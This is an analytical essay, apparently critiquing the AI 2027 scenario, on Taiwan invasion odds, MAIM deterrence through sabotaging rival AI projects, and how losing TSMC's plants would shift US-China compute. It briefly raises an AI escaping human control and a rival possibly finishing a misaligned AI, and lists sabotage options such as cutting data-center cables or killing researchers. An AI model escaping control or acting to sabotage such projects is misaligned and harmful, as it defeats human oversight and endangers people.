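Diplomacy in late 2026 is calmer than in the story. Trump went to Beijing in May and hosted Xi in Washington in September. He has held up an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip," and he said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while Trump was in office. If Beijing can win concessions on arms sales by talking, it has less reason to risk a war. But a thaw could also tempt China to attack later, if it leaves Taiwan with fewer weapons or makes American help look doubtful. The officials quoted by The Straits Times were divided on whether Beijing would wait for the 2028 American election before deciding anything.

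### The odds

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, of about 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. Its author thought the first figure was perhaps a little high and had bet against it. Both figures date from before mid-June 2026, and the October reporting is a reason to lower the one for 2027.

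The two figures also show that bettors gave little special weight to 2027. They leave 15 percentage points for 2028 and 2029 together, or a 19 percent chance of invasion in those two years if none has happened before (15 ÷ 78). Bettors who took the anniversary seriously would have put much more of the risk before the end of 2027. The figures are consistent with a steady risk of war from year to year.

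Expert assessments are broadly similar. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (Von Sydow, 2024) reviews forecasts made from 2013 to 2023. A significant share of experts thought that China would probably use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, not necessarily an invasion, but forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) goes further, arguing that the 2027 countdown causes needless panic and that many observers exaggerate the danger. These numbers are little help with the first argument, which depends on the chance of war given that China knows it is about to lose the AI race. Nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate that chance.

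### Blockade as the likelier form

Much of the evidence against a war is evidence against an invasion in particular. One American official said an invasion would probably be the most difficult operation any military has attempted since Normandy, and that "way too many pieces" were not yet in place. An invasion also takes a long time to prepare. China has spent years modifying ferries in plain view of American analysts, and it could hardly load an army onto them unnoticed. This is a serious problem for linwen's timing, because if China learned about Agent-3 in March, it could not invade that spring unless it had already been preparing to for other reasons.

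A quarantine or blockade needs much less preparation than an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China could move quickly from its frequent exercises around the island to a full blockade, or seize outlying islands to extract concessions. Betting markets gave higher odds to a more limited conflict than to an invasion, and the author roughly agreed. In August 2025, academics, analysts and current and former US officials met at Syracuse University to plan a Chinese campaign from Beijing's point of view. Afterward they thought the usual American scenarios, with huge landings and surprise strikes on American bases, may be badly wrong about China's thinking, according to Isegoria's *Why start a war with America when you might avoid one?* (2025). A government that wants Taiwan without fighting the United States would probably start with something milder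 than an invasion.

Defenders of the story can use this against linwen, but it also makes it harder to explain why the story stays peaceful. If China has an option that is quick, adjustable and some way short of war, its leaders can try it with less certainty about AI. The intelligence agencies' judgment about an invasion in 2027 would not rule it out either. The critics' best argument is therefore that China would impose a quarantine or blockade in 2027, which it could defend as law enforcement while it waited to see what Washington offered.

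China would still have reasons to hesitate. The same American official believes China learned from Ukraine and Iran to move fast once an invasion begins and to avoid a long conflict. A blockade works slowly and would give the United States and its allies weeks to respond. It would also interrupt China's own supply of Taiwanese chips.

### Taiwan's own moves

Taiwan appears in the story mainly as a source of chips. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objected that people who predict an invasion rarely ask what Taiwan would do. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons program until American pressure ended it in the late 1980s. It now builds cruise missiles that the commenter thinks could reach targets such as the Three Gorges Dam.

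Other readers were doubtful. The dam is an enormous mass of concrete that most conventional missiles could not break at an acceptable cost. Taiwan is small and close to China, so it would struggle to protect a nuclear force from a first strike. Trying to build one could also provoke the war. Cheap drones look more promising. One reader argued that hundreds of thousands of them would inflict extremely heavy losses on troops trying to land. They would do less against a blockade, which can operate farther from shore. The post's author was pessimistic about Taiwan's forces generally, citing personnel shortages, poor training and overspending on large warships.

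The long-standing American plan is for Taiwan to hold out until help arrives. Clark's command has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies into the region for this purpose, but Trump's delay of the arms package makes it harder for Taiwan to hold out. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* adds that decades of peace have left the real fighting ability of the Chinese and American militaries unknown. That uncertainty should make a cautious government wait, but it would be less likely to restrain a government that thought waiting meant defeat.

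### How much AI matters in Beijing

American officials explain why China is likely to wait until 2028 by citing corruption, training, elections and the lessons of recent wars, but not AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found no clear sign that Beijing had "woken up" to a race for human-level AI, and the AI Futures Project reached much the same conclusion in its August 2026 review. One reader on LessWrong thinks that Chinese leaders regard training the most advanced models as largely a waste of money and are content to copy them cheaply six months to a year later. If so, they would not start a war over a three-month gap.

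This is the best reply to the first argument, but it may not hold for long. In the story, China's leaders take AI very seriously by mid-2026, and a single dramatic demonstration or theft could persuade the real ones to do the same. The second argument does not depend on how seriously they take AI, and its most dangerous year now seems to be 2028. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, and above all if President Lai Ching-te is reelected, "2028 becomes pretty sporty," as one official put it. AI may have taken over AI research by then. Beijing would face an unwelcome election result and a growing American lead at about the same time, close to the point in the slowdown ending when its leaders consider war.

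## The case that rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects early

A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race could sabotage American AI projects instead of acting against Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to Chinese projects. The best-known version of this argument is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a month before AI 2027 came out. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They expect that if any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. Every state can foresee this, so none should dare to make the bid. If they are right, the race in AI 2027 should stall well before October 2027.

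### The argument for MAIM

If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. If the developers lost control of their AI, it would threaten everyone, including those rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its developers to keep control.

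The most dangerous moment, on this account, is an "intelligence recursion," in which many AIs do AI research without human help. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous difference in ability. This is why the current gap of only months between the United States and China doesn't reassure Hendrycks and Khoja.

The last premise is that states can act on their fears. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

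Sabotage would escalate in steps. States already spy on each other's projects. They could go on to covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks, kinetic strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, explains that starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that China might secretly hire American criminals to cut a data center's fiber-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. Its most extreme example is nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher methods.

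MAIM's proponents also want governments to make this situation more stable by telling each other which kinds of AI development they would attack, accepting inspections, and avoiding hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender replied in the comments that it was both, since states can already cripple each other's projects and should try to preserve that ability even as the technology changes.

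### How AI 2027 differs

AI 2027 cites the MAIM report but gives sabotage a different role. Under MAIM, the country that is behind would threaten the leader's project. In the story, the leader attacks the country that is behind to punish it for a theft, and the attacks don't deter anyone.

In AI 2027, China relies on theft. The same defender of MAIM said that stealing model weights is arguably also a way of maiming a project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. By that standard, China maims OpenBrain when it steals the company's model weights in February 2027. But the theft leaves OpenBrain's data centers running, and within seven months Agent-4 fully automates the company's AI research, which is the line Hendrycks proposes. Even then, China doesn't threaten to disable the data centers if OpenBrain continues.

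The story departs most clearly from MAIM in the slowdown ending. Under MAIM, the United States should settle once China starts making threats, because a war would be worse for it than a slower project. The President races anyway and avoids a war. The AI Futures Project accepts that a rival would be frightened, but the American leaders in its story gamble that the rival won't act.

Tabletop exercises give this version some support. Abecassis had taken part in games based on AI 2027 and on another scenario, *Superintelligence Rising*. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even kinetic strikes stop AI development. He calls this a limited sample. It is also not independent of AI 2027, which was written using similar games, so the players may have shared the scenario's assumptions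 about how well sabotage works.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Neither could gain by striking first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made this work, and doubt that any of them holds for AI:

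| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch | Gradual progress, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Visible threat | Missiles show up in time to react | Projects may be secret, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit back | AI-run attacks could imitate another country's methods |
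| Ability to retaliate survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Developers might rebuild or move their training elsewhere |
| Owners keep control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison sets the wrong standard. MAD rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a dangerous project without waiting for an attack, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Because the saboteur acts first, it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Its victim doesn't need to know who was responsible either, since a developer who expects sabotage from anyone has a reason to hold back.

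This is a good answer to whether sabotage can discourage a project when the attacker is unknown. It is less convincing when combined with the other claim, that early, mild attacks can warn a rival it has crossed a line. If OpenBrain lost a training run, it might blame a software bug, or Russia. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but it can hardly show that Beijing in particular will do something worse next month. To send that message, China would have to take responsibility and accept the risk of retaliation.

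In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of the Cold War. He credits the nuclear peace to neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides remaining able to carry one out. A nuclear power can also wait for an unmistakable attack before it responds, while a government following MAIM has to decide when a rival's research has become intolerable.

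### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's suggested red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's essay objects that this comes very late. A country that waited for such a fleet to start work would have little time left if its spies were slow or its first attack failed. A developer could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. And progress toward the line is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial work, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too.

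In AI 2027, OpenBrain's progress multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 25 in about 18 months. A Chinese official would struggle to say at which figure an attack became legitimate, even with accurate reports from inside the company. Beijing might not have such reports. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than MAIM assumes.

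Inspections could help, and MAIM's proponents hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow them. The MIRI essay describes this reasoning as circular, because a state needs to see inside a rival's project to know when to threaten it, but needs a believable threat to be let in. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but that would amount to blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

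Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney notes that no precise rule determines when a NATO country will shoot down a Russian jet or drone, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be without that risk.

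These examples show that a vague threat can work. But a blackout or a jet crossing a border is an event that both governments can recognize afterward, even if they disagreed beforehand about the exact limit. Automating research over 18 months may never produce such an event. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to give up or delay some benefits of advanced AI.

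### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A government might see a rival cross its red line and still do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk against an uncertain future defeat, and a missile strike would be more dangerous still. China's leaders might decide that possible American domination was the lesser evil. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore China's threat to attack.

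Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out such sabotage, arguing that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders think the task is smaller because the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centers, and crippling those might be enough. The kind of deterrence that is possible depends partly on how much damage cyberattacks could do to such sites, which is a separate technical question.

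A state can deter a rival's project by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that it will regret the project even if it succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable, because the defender needs to threaten only the project itself. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. A rival seems likely to accept a few months' delay for a chance at world dominance, so a state that wanted to stop it would have to threaten punishment, perhaps including wider war.

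Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from an earlier RAND essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, just as it would if it refused and the attack succeeded, so it might as well refuse and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that states could reserve the threat for the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion. A country that complied would then keep most of its program. This works only if countries would settle for AI without a recursion, and in AI 2027 neither side would do so while it believed the other was cheating.

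Convention also favors the developer. Training a large model is normal business, while firing missiles at a data center would shock almost everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but to matter in 2027, the threat would have to seem reasonable before OpenBrain built Agent-4.

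### Hiding projects and starting wars

A country that feared sabotage would want to harden its projects, spread them across many sites or keep them secret. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by doing all this and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind its competitors. They add that a heavily hardened, secretive race would create panic.

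*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects did become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could be left with only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. AI 2027 contains almost exactly this situation. Once the hardened CDZ has blunted the American cyberattacks, the middle steps on MAIM's ladder are gone, and American officials are left discussing kinetic strikes. This is the best argument for the advice against hardening, but it is hard to imagine a government following that advice, because it would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main enemy and to criminals.

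The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, with patchy intelligence and a standing plan to attack. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." A country close to superintelligence might also speed up, hoping to finish in time to block an attack with its AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Rivals with poor information might attack too early anyway, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leaders' models. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, also names Vladimir Putin as a leader who might threaten sabotage because he has little chance of winning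 the race. AI 2027 has a gap here, since Russia does little more in the story than join other countries in demanding a pause.

Abandoning MAIM would not remove the fear behind it. Agreed warnings and inspections would probably make a mistaken attack less likely. But under MAIM, governments would also treat attacks on AI projects as legitimate and keep those projects easy to attack. If talks about warnings and inspections failed, as most talks in AI 2027 do, both sides could have better excuses for sabotage and no better information.

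### Proposals to ride out the danger

RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the fear without threatening anyone's AI project. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centers and the rest of society against AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly favor making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI progress takes, rather than to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

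These proposals reverse MAIM's advice on hardening. Mazarr can recommend this because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no moment at which one country could suddenly disarm the other. If he is right, there would be little reason for a preventive attack. His argument is weaker if research moves as fast as in AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Even then, Mazarr would still have a point about the delay between an invention and a working weapon, since factories and field tests take time.

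### The odds, and what governments think

Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as its proponents predict.

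The first two figures imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a delay of six months or more (0.7 × 0.6), whatever the United States does next. In about 17 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), China carries out these attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Those cases probably carry most of the danger of a great war. These figures are one researcher's judgments about events without precedent. By these estimates, a story without such attacks, like AI 2027's, is slightly more likely than one with them, but the chance of attacks is far too high to ignore.

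As of late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. Early that year, Mazarr wrote that "neither side seems to be thinking this way." American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest, in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden strategic defeat.

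Official silence does not rule out sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that spying on rival AI projects and preparing attacks on data centers are routine for intelligence agencies and cyber forces, even when the stakes are low. But secret preparations cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them. If China were ready to disable American data centers but had never said what would provoke it to, an American company could automate its research without realizing that it risked an attack.

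## What losing Taiwan's chip plants would do to each side

An attack on Taiwan would interrupt the supply of new AI chips but would not affect the chips already running in American data centers. When China's hawks urge action against the island in August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, a sevenfold lead that China could narrow only by adding chips faster than the Americans. How much an attack helped China would depend mainly on how long the race continued and how many of China's own new chips came from Taiwan.

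### A rough calculation

The story includes no estimate of what the hawks' plan would achieve, but its figures can be used to make one. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the story's compute figures, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production for a factor of 1.65.

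Suppose, for illustration, that the United States starts the year with 70 units of compute and China with 10, and that both would normally grow 2.25 times over the year. An attack then removes 80 percent of the American additions, because TSMC makes slightly more than that share of American AI chips in the story. The United States adds 17.5 units instead of the usual 87.5 (70 × 1.25), which brings its total to 87.5, while China grows to 22.5. The American advantage falls from 7 times to about 3.9.

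China would lose chips too. A note by the AI Futures Project divides the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China gains in the year to mid-2026 into about 800,000 from Huawei's chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. Foreign chips therefore provide about 47 percent of China's new compute (0.7 of 1.5 million), and TSMC presumably makes most of them. If China loses those foreign chips as well, it ends the year with 16.7 units and the American advantage is about 5.3.

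| Time since the attack | US advantage if only American supply is cut | US advantage if both countries' supply is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 times | 7.0 times |
| 3 months | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 years | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The right-hand column is probably the better guide to a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling once fighting began. But by August 2027 the breakdown of China's chip supply by source is a year old, and American export controls have tightened since. If those controls had already reduced China's foreign supply, China would have less to lose, and the result would lie between the two columns.

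A year after an attack cut off Taiwan's chips, the United States would have the compute it would otherwise have had after a little more than three months, putting it almost nine months behind schedule. China would be four to five months behind, or about half as far.

On these assumptions China never catches up, because even at a fifth of its normal rate, the United States would still add 1.4 times as much as China. But Dean puts TSMC's share of the market at about 90 percent. If the United States lost that share of its new chips and China lost none, China would overtake it after about three years and nine months.

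The one-year figures also depend on how fast the world's AI computing capacity grows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace the figures would be worse for the United States, at 3.1 and 4.6. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, says that growth has already slowed to about 2.2-fold a year and projects only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An attack in 2031 would reduce the American advantage only from 7.0 to 5.9 in its first year, even if China lost nothing.

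### Why the speed of the takeoff matters

In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of 2027, only a few months after the hawks make their case. Three months after an attack, American companies would have about 15 percent less compute than they would otherwise. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because chips already shipped from Taiwan would keep arriving at data centers for a while.

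A 15 percent shortage would still slow OpenBrain a little, because its AIs have more ideas than they have the compute to test. Dean expects experiments to use 35 percent of the leading company's compute by late 2027. But DeepCent has the same problem with far fewer chips. OpenBrain's progress during those months also comes largely from better algorithms, which let it do more with the chips it has.

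In a slower takeoff, the shortage would have time to build up. When compute grows 2.25-fold a year, about 80 percent of the chips in use at any time are less than two years old. A country that received few new chips for two years would therefore lack most of the compute it had expected, including the compute for its largest training runs. The attack could decide a race lasting until 2030, even though it would barely affect one ending in December.

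### What would happen to the plants

The calculation is for a permanent cutoff, but a blockade might end with the plants intact. They could not run normally for long during one, though. Fortune (2023) quoted an assessment that keeping them going without imported materials and maintenance services would be "extraordinarily difficult." TSMC could later make up some of the production lost in a short blockade, but a long one would have almost the same effect as destroying the plants.

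In a shooting war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Even undamaged plants might be useless to an occupier. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. TechCentral carried a report, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC can disable these machines if China invades, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do so remotely.

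China might still capture some of TSMC's technology and expertise. But much of the company's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' skills and in knowledge that only a few people have, and China would struggle to win their cooperation after a war. Capturing the plants would therefore do little to increase China's chip supply, and China would benefit mainly from the United States losing its own.

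*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other manufacturers might need about 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Because these estimates differ so much, the two- and three-year figures in the table are at least as relevant as the one-year figures. The longer-term figures are also the least reliable, since both countries would be building new plants by then.

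The United States would find it harder to stop China's own plants without bombing them, which it might do, especially if China had bombed TSMC. China could also try to disable American plants with cyberattacks, but the United States might respond in kind. If both countries lost the ability to make chips, the United States' larger stock of existing chips would matter even more.

A negotiated settlement could be worse for the United States than the loss of the plants. China might offer to lift a blockade in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's and ASML's technology. An American government that did not expect superintelligence might think this a small concession to avoid a war, or even welcome a new market for American companies. American chip supply would recover, but China's would grow faster than it had before the crisis. The table doesn't cover this case.

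### Advanced production outside Taiwan

In late 2026 the main alternative to Taiwan's plants is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. Its first plant has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips use a version of this process, but Dean expected their successors to move to 3 nanometers. TSMC plans to start mass-producing 3-nanometer chips at its second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027 and more advanced chips at a third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date.

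Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona plant in 2025, but equipment was not due to start moving in until the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC then has to get the production line working reliably, and customers have to check their designs on it. If China attacked in the spring or summer of 2027, the United States would probably have only the first Arizona plant in operation.

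TSMC's planned capacity in Arizona is very small compared with its capacity in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity and 87 percent of its employees are in Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) reported that the island's 3-nanometer plants should be able to process 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a plant cuts its chips.) TSMC expects its whole Arizona campus to process "tens of thousands" a month.

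Estimates for later years differ because they count different things. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) gave a forecast by Taiwan's economy ministry that 85 percent of production of chips more advanced than 5 nanometers will be in Taiwan and 15 percent in the United States in 2030. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to make about 30 percent of TSMC's 2-nanometer and more advanced chips once all the announced plants are complete. SemiMedia reported a forecast that Taiwan will make about 55 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2030, a figure that includes other manufacturers such as Samsung and Intel. All three imply that losing Taiwan would hurt the United States less in the 2030s than in 2027, though still severely.

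The Arizona plant could make more AI chips than its size suggests. It is making over 100 million chips for Apple's products in 2026, and in an emergency the US government could presumably push TSMC to make AI chips there instead. Dean estimated that AI chips would use no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity by 2027. If Arizona had 5 percent of TSMC's total advanced capacity and used all of it for AI, it would replace about an eighth of the wafers AI companies had lost.

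But turning a wafer into finished AI chips also requires advanced packaging, which connects each processor closely to stacks of very fast memory. Dean expected packaging and memory, rather than wafers, to limit AI chip production through 2027. TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging, and its first packaging plant in Arizona was still in early construction in 2026. Unless another company could take over the work, Arizona might produce processors that nobody could turn into usable AI chips. In the short term, Taiwan's packaging plants may be as hard to replace as its chip plants.

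### Pooling American compute

The seven-to-one advantage belongs to American companies as a group. OpenBrain alone has 20 of the 70 American units, twice as many as China. In the illustration, after a year in which both countries lost their Taiwanese chips, OpenBrain would have 25 units to China's 16.7, or 1.5 times as many. A Chinese hawk could reasonably find this much more encouraging than the national figures.

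The White House could reverse that with its plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centers, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. If it did this as the attack began, OpenBrain would have 62.5 units a year later, or 3.75 times China's compute. If China lost no chips, OpenBrain would still have 2.8 times as much. OpenBrain's compute lead over China would be larger than before the attack, although the lead of the United States as a whole would be smaller.

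The United States can pool its compute only once, and China can't do much to match it because DeepCent already uses most of China's compute. The pooled US project would keep at least its original two-to-one advantage for more than four years if both countries lost their Taiwanese chip supply, or for about 20 months if only the United States did.

The story's estimate that pooling American companies' compute would give OpenBrain two and a half times as much as it had seems reasonable. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and the five leading American AI companies together used about 6.1 million. Pooling all of it would have given OpenAI three and a half times as much as it had. Not all of that would be available for research, since OpenAI used about half its compute that year to run its products for users. The AI Futures Project warns that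 the takeover would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted.

### Whether an attack would leave room to slow down

The LessWrong post that reran the story's numbers with an invasion added is much gloomier, although it also assumes that OpenBrain absorbs its rivals as soon as the invasion starts. It assumes that American AI companies would receive new chips at as little as one-eighteenth of the previous rate. In the version where research speed is proportional to compute, an invasion in November 2026 would let DeepCent match OpenBrain's total computing to date by October 2028. An invasion in March 2026 would bring that forward to June 2028.

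The post's main concern is safety. If the two companies were level, a pause like the one in the slowdown ending might let DeepCent finish first, possibly with a misaligned AI of its own. The post concludes that an invasion in March 2026 would make the slowdown ending "outright impossible."

Both dates have passed without an invasion, but the argument could apply to a later invasion. The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, apart from a small date error. The post gives December 2028 as 41 months after May 2025, but the correct month is October. The main problem is the assumption that only OpenBrain's chip supply would be cut, even though the post says both countries would have to rely on domestic chips. In the simulation, DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, on top of a one-time 2.5-fold increase when the Chinese companies merge.

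A company's compute can grow fivefold a year while it takes over other companies' chips, but not once it has most of them. In the AI Futures Project's story, China's total compute only doubles in the year to mid-2026. With the post's numbers, DeepCent has more compute than the pooled OpenBrain about 15 months after an invasion in March 2026. If both grew at Dean's rate of 2.25-fold instead, DeepCent would not pass OpenBrain until late 2028, even without losing any Taiwanese chips.

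The result also depends on the theft of Agent-2. In the version where compute matters less, the post finds that the United States would keep its lead despite an invasion if China had not stolen the model. The combination of theft and invasion brings the two sides so close.

The worry about safety still applies after these corrections, but less strongly. In August 2027, OpenBrain has a two-to-one advantage in compute but a lead of only two months, so a country can have many more chips and still have little time to spare. When OpenBrain slows down in the story, it has five times DeepCent's compute. A year after an attack, even with pooled compute, it would have between 2.8 and 3.75 times as much. OpenBrain could probably still pause in some form, but it would have less margin if the pause went on too long.

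### Whether an attack would delay advanced AI

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, which a reader posted soon after AI 2027 came out, is an alternative scenario in which both countries run short of chips. A trade war causes a depression in 2025 and largely cuts American companies off from Taiwanese chips by early 2026. China invades Taiwan late that year, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant so that China can't use it. Replacements will take more than four years to build. DeepCent develops a model slightly better than its best human researcher, but the model only triples the speed of research, and by the end of 2027 AI progress has almost stopped.

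An alternative scenario accepts most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. It is meant to show that superhuman AI by 2030 is not inevitable, and its writer doesn't consider it the most likely future. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that losing Taiwan's chip production could plausibly prevent human-level AI from arriving in 2027. His main complaint was that the story ends too soon. He wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029, at what point human-level AI would arrive, and how things would turn out for humanity.

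If AI companies had to wait four years for new plants, they would miss about a 26-fold increase in compute, based on the scenario's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year (2.25⁴). Researchers in the scenario believe they can still make AI about 100 times more efficient before reaching theoretical limits, a gain almost four times as large.

These gains might come slowly. In the scenario, the cost of compute halves by the end of 2027. At one halving a year, a hundredfold improvement would take six to seven years, so the shortage could hold AI back into the 2030s. But if AI made research much more than three times faster, the same improvement might take only a year or two.

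The scenario keeps the speedup low by assuming that copies of one model think too much alike to work as a large team, so DeepCent's thousands of copies are about as useful as ten extremely fast colleagues. One commenter called this assumption very questionable and thought it was an important point of disagreement. AI 2027 assumes the opposite, and its hundreds of thousands of Agent-4 copies speed up research about 50-fold despite being short of compute for experiments. If AI 2027 is closer to the truth, destroying TSMC in late 2026 would delay superintelligence by much less than the time needed to rebuild the plants.

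## Whether cyberattacks can stop a hardened data center

Cyberattacks can disrupt chips that are already running, so they could hurt a rival's AI project much sooner than the loss of Taiwan's chip plants would. In AI 2027, cyberattacks slow China's project but never stop it. The estimated slowdown ranges from almost nothing in early 2027 to 40 percent in early 2028.

### The scenario's estimates

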